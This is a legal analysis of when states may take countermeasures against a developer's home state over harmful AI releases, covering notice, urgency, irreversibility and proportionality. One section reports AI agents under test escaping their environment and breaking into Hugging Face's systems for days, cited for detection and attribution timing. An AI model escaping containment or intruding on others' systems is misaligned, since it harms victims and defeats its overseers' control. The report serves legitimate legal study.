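Most states have not taken a position on countermeasures. Chen and colleagues counted 33 published national positions in 2024, and those of Iran, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Pakistan and the African Union did not mention countermeasures. Brazil questioned whether the International Law Commission had gone beyond existing custom. China told the Commission in 2001 that countermeasures needed restrictions to prevent abuse, and in 2017 it strongly opposed a UN expert report that would have endorsed them in cyberspace. China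 has since said less on the subject, which Chen and colleagues link to its own law against foreign sanctions, because it might need to justify some measures under that law as countermeasures.

An affected state facing a Chinese developer should therefore expect China to insist on full procedure. The affected state should also check the latest statement from the developer's home state, because the positions in the table date from 2018 to 2023 and governments still publish and revise them.

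### Do these positions apply to an AI release?

Governments claimed these exceptions for operations that depend on surprise. If an injured state warns that it is about to disable a server, the owner can move the data or close the security hole within minutes. The affected state would face the same problem if it planned to hack a developer's servers to shut down a hosted model, because a warning might give the developer time to copy the model to another data centre. The British and Israeli positions would help it most in that case.

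A trade measure is different. If the injured state suspends equal treatment in public contracts, as in the model letter, it must publish the change so that its own agencies can apply it. The home state cannot prevent the suspension by learning of it a week early. Some companies may hurry to sign contracts before the deadline, which would weaken the measure but not defeat it. Israel accepted in its 2020 statement that prior notice was more realistic in fields such as international trade.

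The European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument also shows that warnings are practical in trade disputes. Before imposing trade restrictions, the EU must normally ask the foreign government to stop its economic pressure and must try to negotiate an end to the dispute. A state that suspended a trade agreement over an AI release without warning could not plausibly claim that such steps were unworkable.

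The British wording covers responses to covert cyber intrusions and does not limit those responses to cyber operations, so Britain could in theory claim the exception for a trade measure taken after an intrusion like the one in Australia. But Britain would still have to show that secrecy was necessary, which is very hard to do for a published tariff.

A home state that has denied a duty to warn others would find it hard to complain that it received no warning itself. This gives some legal cover to a state that responds to an American or British developer by cyber means. Relying on the same argument for a trade measure would be unwise, because neither government has said that notice is unnecessary for trade measures.

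### Covert countermeasures

A countermeasure is meant to make the responsible state change its conduct, and that state can hardly respond to pressure it does not notice. Suppose the injured state secretly corrupts a hosted model's files so that the model stops working. The developer may assume a hardware fault and restore a backup. The responsible state would then never learn that anyone had accused it of a breach, or what it should do about it.

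The Chinese team in the expert group therefore argued that the responsible state must be able to perceive even an urgent countermeasure, according to Chen and colleagues. It said the injured state must give notice when it acts or promptly afterwards. The European team accepted that an injured state may skip prior notice that would reveal sensitive methods, but also expected notice afterwards. A state that never acknowledged its operation would not meet either team's standard.

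If direct action can be a countermeasure, as Dias maintains, a state may still succeed in secret, because disabling a model may stop the attacks without any need to persuade the home state. But the attacks may soon resume if the developer can restore the model. Secret action also cannot obtain compensation or better supervision, because the home state has to know what is being asked of it.

Secrecy also prevents the home state from judging whether the response was proportionate or when it should end, and the home state may blame another country for the damage. If it later traces the operation to the injured state, it will see an intrusion with no stated reason.

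An injured state can usually give notice without revealing its methods. Chen and colleagues agree with the literal reading of Article 52, under which the notice need not specify the countermeasures. The injured state could write that it will take lawful measures if the attacks continue past a certain date, without naming the server, method or hour. The home state would then know of the claim and could still prevent the operation by complying. The warning might alert developers in the home state, but it would not reveal which weakness the injured state had found.

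Preparing such an operation may also be unlawful. A national position in CCDCOE's collection states that, before any wrongful act has occurred, the law of state responsibility cannot justify exploiting weaknesses in foreign networks or placing "logic bombs" (hidden code that does damage when a set condition is met) there. On that view, an affected state could not plant one in a developer's servers in case of a future release.

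Secret operations cannot easily create a customary exception for secrecy either. In its 2018 conclusions on identifying custom, the Commission took the view that practice counts only if other states know of it. Governments that want such an exception have to argue for it openly, as Britain has done.

### What happens when a state skips a step

If an injured state has a valid complaint and chooses a proportionate countermeasure but gives no warning, one view is that the countermeasure loses its legal excuse and becomes an ordinary breach. Another view is that it remains lawful and the state is responsible only for a separate procedural breach.

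The text favours the stricter view, because Article 22 excuses an act "if and to the extent" that it is a countermeasure taken in accordance with the chapter that contains Article 52. Chen and colleagues report that the European team in the expert group similarly considered that a state commits a wrong of its own if it fails to meet the substantive and procedural requirements.

Two International Court of Justice cases offer some support for the more lenient view, though neither concerned countermeasures. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court declared that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform the river commission, but did not order Uruguay to dismantle the mill. In *Nicaragua*, the Court held that the duty to report self-defence to the UN Security Council was not part of customary international law, but that a failure to report could suggest that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

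The compensation an injured state owes can depend on whether failing to give notice removes the legal excuse for its countermeasure or is a separate breach. Suppose the state should have given seven days' notice but suspends equal treatment in public contracts without warning, and the home state's companies lose €3 million a day. After 40 days, they have lost €120 million. If the missing notice removes the excuse, the injured state may have to compensate the home state for all of it. If the missing notice is a separate breach, the home state can plausibly claim only the €21 million lost in the first week.

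The consequence of skipping a step probably depends on which step it was. *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* makes the demand a condition of a lawful countermeasure, so a state that omits it should lose its legal excuse for the measure. A tribunal that doubted whether customary law requires notice and an offer to negotiate could treat their absence as a separate breach, or as evidence that the state meant to punish rather than persuade. But an injured state should not rely on such leniency, because the wording of Article 22 is against it.

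A late warning should still help. The excuse under Article 22 applies only while its conditions are met, so an injured state that makes its demand ten days into a measure, and gives the home state a fair chance to respond, can argue that the measure is lawful from then on. It would remain responsible for the earlier period. It would be safer to suspend the measure, complete the missing steps and then resume it.

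In its comments in the United Nations compilation, Britain argued that an injured state should lose the right to take countermeasures if it waits so long that it has clearly waived that right. Article 45 of the final Articles contains a similar general rule. A delay like the one before Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion should not count, because a state cannot accept a breach it does not know about.

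### The risk of error and the home state's right to respond

Following proper procedure does not protect a state that has misjudged the facts or the law. According to CCDCOE, international tribunals tend to require "clear and convincing evidence" for such claims, which means showing that they are substantially more likely than not to be true. An affected state might use its hospitals' records to meet that standard for the attacks themselves and still fail to prove what the home state knew.

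The legal risk is at least as great. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a worked example about a state that tolerates cyber operations from its territory, treats due diligence as binding, but lists Canada, Israel, New Zealand and Britain among the governments that call it a voluntary norm in cyberspace. A state that took a countermeasure against one of those four could prove every fact and still lose if the tribunal found that no duty existed.

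If the countermeasure is unlawful, the home state becomes an injured state. It can demand that the measure end, claim compensation and take countermeasures of its own, subject to the same conditions. If the countermeasure is lawful, the home state is limited to retorsion and other lawful responses. In practice, each government may believe it is the injured party and may suspend another agreement in reply.

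### When a court takes over

Article 52(3) bars countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. The injured state must then also suspend any countermeasures it has already taken, without undue delay. According to the commentary in *Countermeasures*, it can then ask the court for provisional measures, temporary orders that protect its rights until the final decision. In the hosted case, it could ask the court to order the home state to ensure that the attackers' accounts stay closed.

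The rule applies only if the case is before a court that exists and can act. If the two states agree to set up a special arbitral tribunal, the dispute is not pending until the tribunal's members are appointed, which can take months. A complaint to the Security Council does not count because the Council is a political body. A private company's claim against the home state does not trigger the rule either, but according to the commentary, it makes countermeasures justifiable only in exceptional cases. This could matter if a hospital company from the injured state had already started its own arbitration.

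The two governments may also disagree about whether the wrong has ceased. The home state might pass a new AI safety law and say it now exercises due diligence, while the injured state considers the law too weak. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body dealt with a similar disagreement in 2008. The European Communities had replaced their ban on hormone-treated beef and argued that American and Canadian trade retaliation should stop while the dispute was pending. According to the United Nations compilation in *Countermeasures*, the Appellate Body found that Article 52 did not support this argument and that countermeasures could continue until the responsible state had fully complied. The ruling concerned WTO-authorised retaliation, but it suggests that a home state cannot end countermeasures just by declaring that it has complied.

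Countermeasures remain available while the wrongful act continues, but the Chatham House paper advises states to consider whether the other side could exploit delays in the proceedings and whether compulsory proceedings would aggravate the dispute. An injured state whose hospitals are under attack every day would have a strong reason to continue its countermeasures.

Under Article 52(4), the injured state may resume countermeasures if the home state fails to take part in the court case in good faith, for example by refusing to appear, ignoring an order for provisional measures or rejecting the final judgment.

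This procedure will rarely be used in a dispute over AI, because international courts need the consent of both states. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, many of them with exceptions. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, and China does not accept it. Some treaties let either party take disputes about them to the Court, and Iran and Nicaragua have both used treaties of friendship and commerce to sue the United States. But there is no general treaty on unsafe AI releases that a state could use in this way.

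The home state may find it easier to reach a court than the affected state. If the affected state suspends a trade or aviation agreement, that agreement may let the home state take the suspension to arbitration. In 2020 the International Court of Justice held that the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization could hear Qatar's complaints about closed airspace, even though Saudi Arabia and its allies had argued that the closures were lawful countermeasures. An affected state could therefore have no forum for its complaint about the model, yet have to defend its response before a tribunal, which might ask for proof that it had made a demand. The affected state's lawyers should read an agreement's disputes clause before choosing to suspend it.

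### Countermeasures that states do not call by that name

Governments seldom present their measures as countermeasures, as Dias notes, so the customary rules on procedure are hard to establish. A government that gives no notice may believe the law does not require it, or may be relying on a different justification. For the same reason, a government could have taken a countermeasure over an AI release without saying so.

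The examples in the commentary to Article 54, in *Countermeasures*, show the difficulty. After Suriname's military government cracked down on the opposition in December 1982, the Netherlands suspended a development aid treaty. When fighting resumed in Yugoslavia in 1991, the European Community immediately suspended a cooperation agreement, although the agreement allowed only for termination on six months' notice. Both relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground in treaty law for ending or suspending an agreement, and neither claimed a right to take countermeasures.

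An affected state would gain little by copying them. The International Court of Justice interprets that ground narrowly, and rejected it when Hungary used it to defend its withdrawal from the Danube project. A state relying on that ground must also normally notify the other party and wait at least three months under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, except in cases of special urgency. That is much longer than the week in the model letter.

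A state that calls its measure a countermeasure only afterwards may also fail to convince a court. In 2008 Greece objected to its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, joining NATO, although it had promised in a 1995 agreement not to block the country from joining international organisations under a provisional name. Greece later argued that the objection could be justified as a countermeasure, but the International Court of Justice rejected this in 2011. The court found only one breach by the neighbour, the use of a prohibited symbol, which had ended in 2004, and was not persuaded that Greece had objected in order to stop it. A court would have similar grounds to doubt an affected state that blocked a foreign model in March for privacy reasons and first called the block a countermeasure in September.

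## Urgent countermeasures when harm spreads quickly

Under Article 52(2), an injured state may take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights" without first giving notice or offering to negotiate. The provision begins "Notwithstanding paragraph 1 (b)", so it lifts only those two duties. The state must still make the demand required by subparagraph (a) and meet all the other conditions for countermeasures.

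The commentary in *Countermeasures* supports this reading. It presents the exception as a departure from "this second requirement", meaning the notice and the offer. It also assumes that the responsible state "refuses to cease" its wrongful act, which suggests that someone has already asked it to stop.

### Whether extreme urgency also excuses the demand

At least five governments say that a state can take urgent countermeasures against cyber operations without first demanding that the responsible state comply, and some scholars agree. They argue mainly that a demand is meant to give the other state a chance to comply. If the damage will be complete before any government could react, that chance is worthless and waiting only adds to the harm. Dias also reports concerns that a demand might expose the injured state's secret cyber capabilities or prompt the responsible state to move its operation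 out of reach. An injured state that can disable the attacking computers itself may also see little point in asking for help.

The text of Article 52(2) is the most obvious difficulty for this argument. The International Law Commission wrote that provision to deal with urgency and named subparagraph (b) but not (a), so the omission of (a) is unlikely to be an oversight. Dias cites the Czech Republic's 2024 position paper, among other authorities, for applying the demand requirement strictly in cyberspace.

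Dias notes that in urgent cases the injured state could take its countermeasure immediately after making a demand. The demand need not mention any planned response, so it does not reveal what the injured state can do. It may still alert the other state, but the injured state can limit that risk by acting within minutes.

Even when a demand leaves only minutes for a reply, the home state learns from it which breach the countermeasure concerns and what would end the measure. After an AI release, the demand may also be how the home state's government first hears of a breach. An injured state that has had time to identify the model and prepare a response has also had time to send a two-line message. The better view is therefore that the injured state must always make a demand, though in an emergency it may allow very little time for an answer.

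### Assets that can leave within minutes

The commentary in *Countermeasures* gives a financial reason for the exception to the notice requirement. A state that refuses to comply may try to protect itself from countermeasures, for example by withdrawing its money from banks in the injured state, and it can do this so quickly that notice would defeat its own purpose. The commentary lists temporary stay orders, temporary asset freezes "and similar measures" as steps that could qualify as urgent, depending on the circumstances.

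Crawford (1994) argued in *Counter-measures as Interim Measures* that a freezing order would usually be "waste paper" if the target had advance warning. He considered a freeze a classic interim measure because its effects are reversible, it does not infringe basic human rights, and its cost is easy to calculate. Confiscation can transfer ownership in a single act, whereas a freeze only temporarily prevents the owner from disposing of the property.

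Earlier drafts of the Articles tried to cover such cases with an exception for "interim measures of protection", a term they did not define. Willem Riphagen, the special rapporteur in the early 1980s, would have limited the exception to measures within the injured state's own jurisdiction. Crawford pointed out that "interim" could still mean only that the state had acted before a court ruled, in which case even a permanent measure might qualify. A 1993 draft dropped the category and let the injured state act just before or while offering to settle the dispute. This solved the problem of freezes, but Crawford objected that it also allowed much more drastic action without warning.

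The final text requires the measure to be "urgent" and "necessary" but defines neither word. It does not repeat Riphagen's limit, so it does not expressly exclude an operation on a server abroad. But such an operation differs greatly from the examples of stays and freezes, which a state usually carries out through its own courts and banks.

In a dispute over an AI release, the clearest use of Article 52(2) would be to freeze the home state's own funds after it had committed a wrong and received a demand, when the affected state had reason to think the money was about to leave the country. As Crawford acknowledged, such freezes are more useful to countries with major financial centres. Many affected states would hold too little of the home state's money for a freeze to matter.

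### Harm that spreads within hours

According to the commentary in *Countermeasures*, an urgent measure may preserve the injured state's "rights in the subject matter of the dispute" as well as its right to take countermeasures. Asset flight threatens the right to take countermeasures. In the hosted case, where criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, the subject matter of the dispute is the affected state's right to have the home state take reasonable steps against the attacks. That right becomes less useful with every hour of inaction. On an ordinary reading, a measure that stops the attacks preserves that right, so Article 52(2) can cover harm that spreads quickly. However, the commentary gives no example of this kind, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

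The word "necessary" is a greater obstacle to acting without notice. Fast harm seldom makes it necessary to omit the notice, because a notice takes no longer to send than a demand. The injured state can send both in one message, together with the offer to negotiate, and act an hour later. Article 52(2) then lets it act before the home state has had a real opportunity to reconsider. The injured state has a good reason to withhold the notice only if a warning would let the target escape the measure.

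Whether a countermeasure is urgent also depends on how it works. Suspending equal treatment in public contracts costs the home state's companies money over months. It can stop ongoing attacks only by persuading the home state to intervene, and a threat to suspend might persuade it just as well. The suspension is therefore not urgent, even though stopping the attacks is. The affected state could instead block the connection between the attackers' software and the model, which works immediately and without the home state's help.

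Many direct measures need no legal excuse. A hospital can disconnect its own computers, and a government can often rely on its domestic law or an exception in a trade agreement. Article 52(2) matters for the measures that do need one, such as a nationwide block that breaks a trade commitment with no suitable exception, or an operation on the developer's servers.

The exception also does not permit countermeasures before the home state has committed a wrong. If most of the damage happens before then, the affected state must rely on measures that break no obligation, or on a plea of necessity.

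### Limits on an urgent measure

Chen and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what "urgency" means in cyberspace, and their Chinese team thought the meaning of "necessary" also needed more work.

The text and commentary together suggest that a measure is urgent if the injured state would lose a right it is trying to protect, or the ability to take the measure, in the time needed to give notice and allow the other state a fair chance to respond. The seriousness of the harm is a separate matter. An attack that killed patients last month is far graver than one that is disrupting hospital appointments today, but the state injured by the first attack may be able to give a week's notice without losing either the right or the ability to act.

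The International Court of Justice uses a stricter test for provisional measures, ordering them only if there is a real and imminent risk that the rights in dispute will be irreparably harmed before its final decision. Crawford criticised Riphagen's draft for not suggesting that a state's own interim measures should resemble those a court might order. The final Articles do not require this either, but a government could usefully ask whether a court would have ordered something similar.

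An urgent measure should also be narrow. If several measures would work and only one has reversible effects, the affected state must choose that one, though according to Dias it need not look for the most reversible measure available. If blocking a model's connections and corrupting the developer's files would both stop the attacks, the state should therefore block the connections. Dias also calls for extra precaution with cyber operations, because malicious software can spread beyond its target. This precaution is especially important in an emergency, when the state has little time to find out who else depends on the same servers.

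An injured state that acts in haste may be excused for some imprecision about proportionality, which Dias says a tribunal should assess in light of the state's circumstances when it acted. But the state has no such excuse if it is mistaken about whether the home state broke international law.

Lawyers may also disagree about what happens when the urgency ends. The European team in Chen and colleagues thought the injured state must then end the countermeasure. That rule suits an emergency block but not an asset freeze. If the injured state had to release the assets as soon as it gave notice, the home state could withdraw them the next day and the exception would achieve nothing.

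A better reading is that when the urgency ends, the injured state loses only its permission to act without notice. It must then complete the steps it skipped. If the wrong continues, the state may keep the measure in place as an ordinary countermeasure, as long as it remains proportionate. Under Article 53, the state must end the measure as soon as the home state has stopped the wrong and made reparation.

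Some urgent measures should end sooner than Article 53 requires. In 1994, Crawford proposed treating the purpose of a countermeasure as met once a quick procedure for deciding the dispute had begun and the injured state was no longer suffering avoidable damage. He proposed this as good policy, whether or not it was existing law. It is a sensible guide for an emergency block, because the injured state no longer needs the block once the attacks have stopped, even if the governments are still arguing about compensation.

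Article 52(2) does not specify whether a state must give notice after taking an urgent measure. Paragraph 1 covers only what a state must do "before" taking countermeasures, so the text alone does not clearly require notice afterwards. Both teams of experts still expected states to give notice later. The home state will soon discover a freeze or a block, so the affected state should send the notice within hours and include the offer to negotiate.

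### How quickly a state can detect and attribute the harm

The exception for urgent countermeasures is useful only if the affected state learns of the harm in time and can identify the model and the home state. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion shows how much time can pass between harm, its discovery and the identification of its source. It was not a dispute between states, so it is evidence only about timing.

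Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first action that investigators recovered to 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July and stayed for about two and a half days, until the company cut off their access on 13 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator rights over several of the company's clusters (groups of linked computers). A government that needed a week to agree on the wording of a notice would have sent it only after the intrusion was over.

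Accounts differ on when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests that it noticed almost at once. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests a day or two later. Either way, an automated monitoring system helped the company find the intrusion within days.

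Finding the source took longer. Hugging Face used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. It ran an open-weight model on its own machines because commercial AI services had refused to process the attack data, as their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. After this analysis, the company still did not know which model had driven the attack, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

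According to Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, OpenAI identified the source of the attack five days after the attack was disclosed. In Willison's timeline, OpenAI began investigating the escape from its test environment on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then the attack had been over for a week.

An affected state in the same position would not have known which country to send a demand to. If it guessed wrongly, it would have no excuse for breaking its obligations to an innocent state. Better analysis of the victim's records might not help, because the decisive evidence may be in the developer's logs.

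Uncertainty about the source of an attack is also a reason to keep the urgency exception narrow. Chen and colleagues point out that cyber activity is hard to trace, and that prior notice gives both governments a chance to clarify the facts before one blames the wrong state. A state that skips notice in the first hours of an attack gives up this check when its evidence is likely to be weakest.

### An illustrative timetable for a hosted release

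Suppose criminals release malicious software that spreads through hospital networks in the affected state. On each computer it reaches, the software gets its next instructions from a hosted model. Network operators in the affected state could block its connection to the model, but a trade agreement guarantees access to the home state's online services, and no exception permits the block.

| Time since first infection | What happens | Legal significance |
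| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 hours | The software enters a hospital's network | The home state does not know of the attack and has probably committed no wrong |
| 6 hours | The affected state's cyber agency detects the same attack at four hospitals | The hospitals can disconnect their computers without breaching any obligation to the home state |
| 10 hours | Investigators find an access key that identifies the model, and the agency asks the developer to close the account | A request to a company is not a demand on its government |
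| 11 hours | The foreign ministry sends the evidence to the home state and asks it to intervene | The home state now knows of the attack and must take reasonable steps |
| 19 hours | The home state has done nothing, and the software has reached 30 hospitals | The home state is arguably in breach, so the ministry makes a formal demand and allows two hours for a response |
| 21 hours | With no reply, the affected state blocks connections to the model for 48 hours and sends a notice with an offer to negotiate | The affected state relies on Article 52(2), because it acts before the home state can respond to the notice |
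| 33 hours | The home state reports that the developer has closed the account | The affected state must check whether the wrong has ended |
| 36 hours | The cyber agency confirms that the attacks have stopped, and the affected state lifts the block | A claim for reparation may remain, but any countermeasure to enforce it needs the ordinary notice and offer |

The demand takes only two of the 21 hours before the block. The affected state spends ten hours detecting the attack and identifying the model, and then another eight waiting for the home state to act. Omitting the demand would save little time and could make the whole measure unlawful.

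The home state would probably dispute the entry at 19 hours. It could argue that eight hours was too short to check foreign evidence and find a legal power to use against the developer. A government that already had an emergency contact at every major developer could reasonably do more in that time than one that had to find a contact first. If a tribunal decided that the home state had needed a full day, the block would have begun before any breach and been unlawful until the breach occurred. The affected state could reduce this risk by waiting longer, but more hospitals might then lose their systems.

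In this example, the affected state sends the notice as the block begins because the home state cannot evade it. If the affected state instead planned to enter the developer's servers and disable the account, it might withhold the notice until the operation was complete. If the attacks had continued, the 48-hour limit would have forced officials to decide before the block expired whether it was still working and whether a smaller one would be enough.

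Urgent countermeasures would not have helped Australia in the Medicare incident, because it learned of the intrusion 84 days later, too late to stop it. Even if the United States had committed a wrong, Australia could only have claimed information, assurances and reparation, and giving a week's notice would probably not have harmed those claims. A risk that OpenAI might delete its records of the run would have been a reason to hurry, but a request to preserve them would have addressed that risk more directly than a countermeasure against the United States.

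Even if OpenAI had reported the intrusion the day it discovered it, the warning would have come almost eight weeks too late for an urgent countermeasure.

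## Releases that cannot be undone

An urgent block can stop criminals from using a hosted model, because every request goes through servers that somebody controls. But if a developer publishes the weights of a model that can guide an attack on a city's water supply, anyone with a copy can run it privately. Early in 2023, the American company Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies stayed in circulation.

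No countermeasure will bring such copies back. The affected state can still press the home state to limit further harm or repair the damage, but only if the home state owes it these measures and can take them. That depends partly on whether the home state's breach is over.

### Completed and continuing breaches

Article 14 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) separates a breach from its effects. A breach consisting of a single act is complete once the state has acted, even if the effects last. A continuing breach lasts as long as the wrongful conduct does. A breach of a duty to prevent an event lasts as long as the event continues.

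The wrong does not continue just because copies of the model still circulate. A breach by torture ends when the torture does, even though the victim may suffer for decades. The copies are similarly an effect of the release, which was the developer's act and not the home state's. Suppose the home state had specific warning of the danger, did nothing, and attackers then used the model to disable a waterworks for nine days. If the home state broke a duty to prevent that attack, the breach lasted nine days. Months of repairs would increase the compensation but would not prolong the breach.

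The home state may also still be failing in its duty if a website under its jurisdiction offers the model and the government knows that attackers get their copies there. According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition*, the duty to stop a wrongful act covers omissions as well as a series of breaches that may continue. The home state could reply that there is no event between attacks, and so nothing to stop. That reply is plausible a year after a single attack, but much less so after three attacks in a month.

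Some duties become impossible to perform after a certain point. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour. France later agreed to keep two of the agents on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but removed both early. New Zealand asked an arbitral tribunal to order their return, and in 1990 the tribunal refused because the three years had run out. A duty to assess a model before its release, if one exists, would raise a similar problem, since it could not be performed after the release. The more general duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm would remain in force.

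### What the home state could still do

| Action by the home state | What it could achieve | Legal basis for demanding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order websites under its jurisdiction to remove the model | New attackers would find it harder to get a copy | Ending a continuing failure |
| Share technical information about the model | Waterworks could recognise and block the attacks it teaches | Ending a continuing failure, if more attacks are likely |
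| Fund defences | Waterworks could replace vulnerable equipment | Reparation, for costs that the breach caused |
| Pay compensation | The injured state would recover its losses | Reparation |
| Guarantee against repetition | A similar release would become less likely | A guarantee of non-repetition, if circumstances require one |

Removing the model from websites is worth demanding even if copies remain elsewhere, because an unskilled attacker may not know where to find them. The home state might object that removal would harm its AI industry more than the attacks harm the injured state. This objection is weakened by the United Nations commentary, under which the duty to stop a breach has no proportionality limit, unlike the duty to restore the earlier situation. The home state could still argue that it has no breach to stop because removal was never a reasonable step.

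Technical information may be more useful than removal. The developer's safety tests may show which control systems the model can attack and which instructions it tends to give. The home state could obtain those results and pass them to the injured state's engineers in confidence, because publishing them would help other attackers.

Money for defences is harder to claim. If the attack exposed a weakness that the waterworks must now repair, the cost of the repair is arguably part of the damage. But the home state's poor supervision does not oblige it to modernise every waterworks in the injured state.

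An injured state can take countermeasures to obtain compensation even after the wrongful act has ended. The commentary in *Countermeasures* explains that otherwise the responsible state could escape countermeasures altogether once the act was over, however serious its consequences.

Guarantees against repetition are especially important when harm is permanent. In 1999 Arizona executed two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand. The authorities had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. Germany asked the International Court of Justice for assurances that the United States would not repeat this failure, and the United States replied that such assurances were unprecedented. The Court held in 2001 that the United States had met the request for a general assurance by committing itself to specific compliance measures. It added that if the same failure occurred again in a case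 that led to a severe sentence, an apology would not be enough. The United States would have to allow a review of the conviction, by means of its own choosing.

An injured state could ask the home state to require independent tests before a developer publishes the parameters of any model with comparable abilities, but it should leave the home state some choice of method. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal went further and specified measures for the smelter itself, to prevent serious fumes in future.

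According to the commentary, if a state has stopped its breach and paid compensation, it is "highly unlikely" that another state could properly take countermeasures over the lack of an apology, and similar considerations apply to guarantees of non-repetition. This reasoning is less suited to guarantees after an AI release, because an apology is usually symbolic, while a rule on testing could prevent another release that nobody can recall. Even so, the injured state would need to show a real risk of repetition and choose a modest measure.

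After paying compensation, the home state must still take care next time. According to an early draft commentary published by the United Nations, a state that has met its duties after a breach must normally still perform the obligation it broke.

### When pressure becomes punishment

Article 49 does not permit punishment. Dias infers from the aims it does permit that a measure is unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, if it can neither stop the breach nor induce reparation. A measure that cannot induce any of the five actions in the table, or anything else the home state owes, can only punish the home state for what happened.

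An injured state could cross this line without meaning to, for example by suspending a trade agreement "until every copy of the model has been deleted". The home state cannot meet that condition, so the suspension would never end. The injured state should instead tie the measure to steps the home state can take, such as removing the model from named websites and paying for the damage. Once the home state has met all its obligations, the injured state has to resume the agreement, even though the model is still circulating.

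When nobody can reverse a release, a severe response may be most useful for deterring other governments from allowing the next one. Dias records earlier suggestions that countermeasures could be used to punish, but finds general agreement today that they may not. A state may therefore press the developer's home state for a guarantee about its future conduct, but may not prolong the home state's losses as a warning to others.

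Dias's test should not depend on whether the pressure is likely to succeed. A small country's trade measures may have little influence on a large home state, so a requirement that they be likely to succeed would deny countermeasures to the states with the fewest alternatives. It should be enough that the home state could end the measure by doing something it is obliged to do.

### Does irreversible harm remove the duty to warn?

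A government facing an open-weight release might argue that it may take countermeasures without warning and explain them afterward. On this view, countermeasures exist to protect a state's rights, and publication can destroy the right to protection from serious harm within hours. Money cannot restore lives, and no court can recall copies already downloaded in 50 countries. If a week's notice would let the developer finish publishing, giving notice would defeat the right it was supposed to protect.

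The argument for acting without notice has some force, because the usual case for waiting assumes that a later remedy can make up for the delay. But while delay could be disastrous before publication, the home state has usually committed no wrong at that point, and the law does not allow anticipatory countermeasures, with or without notice. After publication and an attack, the home state may have committed a wrong, but copies have already spread, so a week's notice would do little further harm.

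The argument applies when a wrong has already begun and another irreversible step is still to come. Suppose attackers have used a published model against several waterworks, the home state refuses to have it removed, and the developer plans to publish a more capable version tomorrow. The injured state may then be able to act without notice under Article 52(2), which already covers urgent measures. Irreversibility would give it more freedom to act only if it also excused the state from first demanding compliance, and that demand takes minutes to send. The measure would still have to address the existing breach, so the injured state could use it to stop the new version only if it could connect that version to the home state's existing obligations.

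Skipping a warning could also lose the best chance of preventing the release. The home state can order a developer on its territory to wait, which the affected state usually cannot, but it may not know of the danger until someone tells it. Warning the home state carries a risk, because a developer that learns of the complaint might publish early to avoid an order. The affected state can reduce that risk by sending its evidence to the home state in confidence and asking it to secure the files before speaking to the company.

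The argument is also easy to abuse, because almost no online publication can be undone. In the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a munition. After Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad, federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. Ordinary online banking now relies on strong encryption. If a government could skip every warning by calling a release permanent and dangerous, it could have made the same claim about PGP. Crawford observed in 1994 that countermeasures were already quite frequent and tended to make disputes worse.

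The affected state's response may also be irreversible. If it destroys a developer's files and then discovers that it misread the evidence, it will have caused permanent damage that it could have avoided by asking for a reply first. The permanence of the harm from a release is a good reason to shorten the time for a reply, but not to act without requesting one.

### Reversible responses

Article 49(3) requires a state to take countermeasures, as far as possible, in a way that lets it resume performing the obligation it has suspended. The test is more about whether performance can resume than whether losses can be reversed. For example, an injured state that suspends equal treatment in public contracts can restore it later, although the home state's companies will not recover the contracts they lost in the meantime.

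Some obligations lose their value while a state withholds performance. The commentary in *Countermeasures* gives the example of a duty to notify another state of an activity, since notice is worthless once the activity has taken place. The duty to choose reversible measures is therefore not absolute, but according to the commentary, inflicting irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

Suppose the developer is preparing a second model and keeps the only copies on its own servers. The injured state could easily reverse a block on downloads from within its territory. If it encrypted the developer's files and kept the key, that would be reversible in principle, although a technical error could make the loss permanent. Deleting the files would be irreversible, and a state that chose to do so would have to show that no gentler measure would have worked, as well as meet every other condition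 for countermeasures.

An injured state that needs money to rebuild its waterworks might want to confiscate the home state's funds rather than freeze them. Lawyers have debated such confiscation since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Opponents argue that confiscation is irreversible and so cannot be a lawful countermeasure. Dias replies that the Articles do not require countermeasures to be completely reversible, and that a state could in theory repay what it seized. But she warns that irreversible measures could easily become punishment. A freeze is much easier to defend, because once the injured state has spent the money on new pumps, repayment depends on a future government's budget.

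### Proportionality and the diverted Danube

The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". The injured state must also consider the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. According to the commentary in *Countermeasures*, those rights include the responsible state's, and the position of other affected states may also be relevant.

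*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* shows why comparing financial losses is not enough to judge proportionality. Czechoslovakia diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of the Danube's water. The International Court of Justice ruled the diversion disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary of its right to an equitable and reasonable share of the river. The Court relied on a 1929 judgment about the River Oder, which held that states along a navigable river have equal rights to use it, and said that modern law had extended this principle to other uses of rivers. The Court also noted the diversion's continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz, a wetland region on the Hungarian side.

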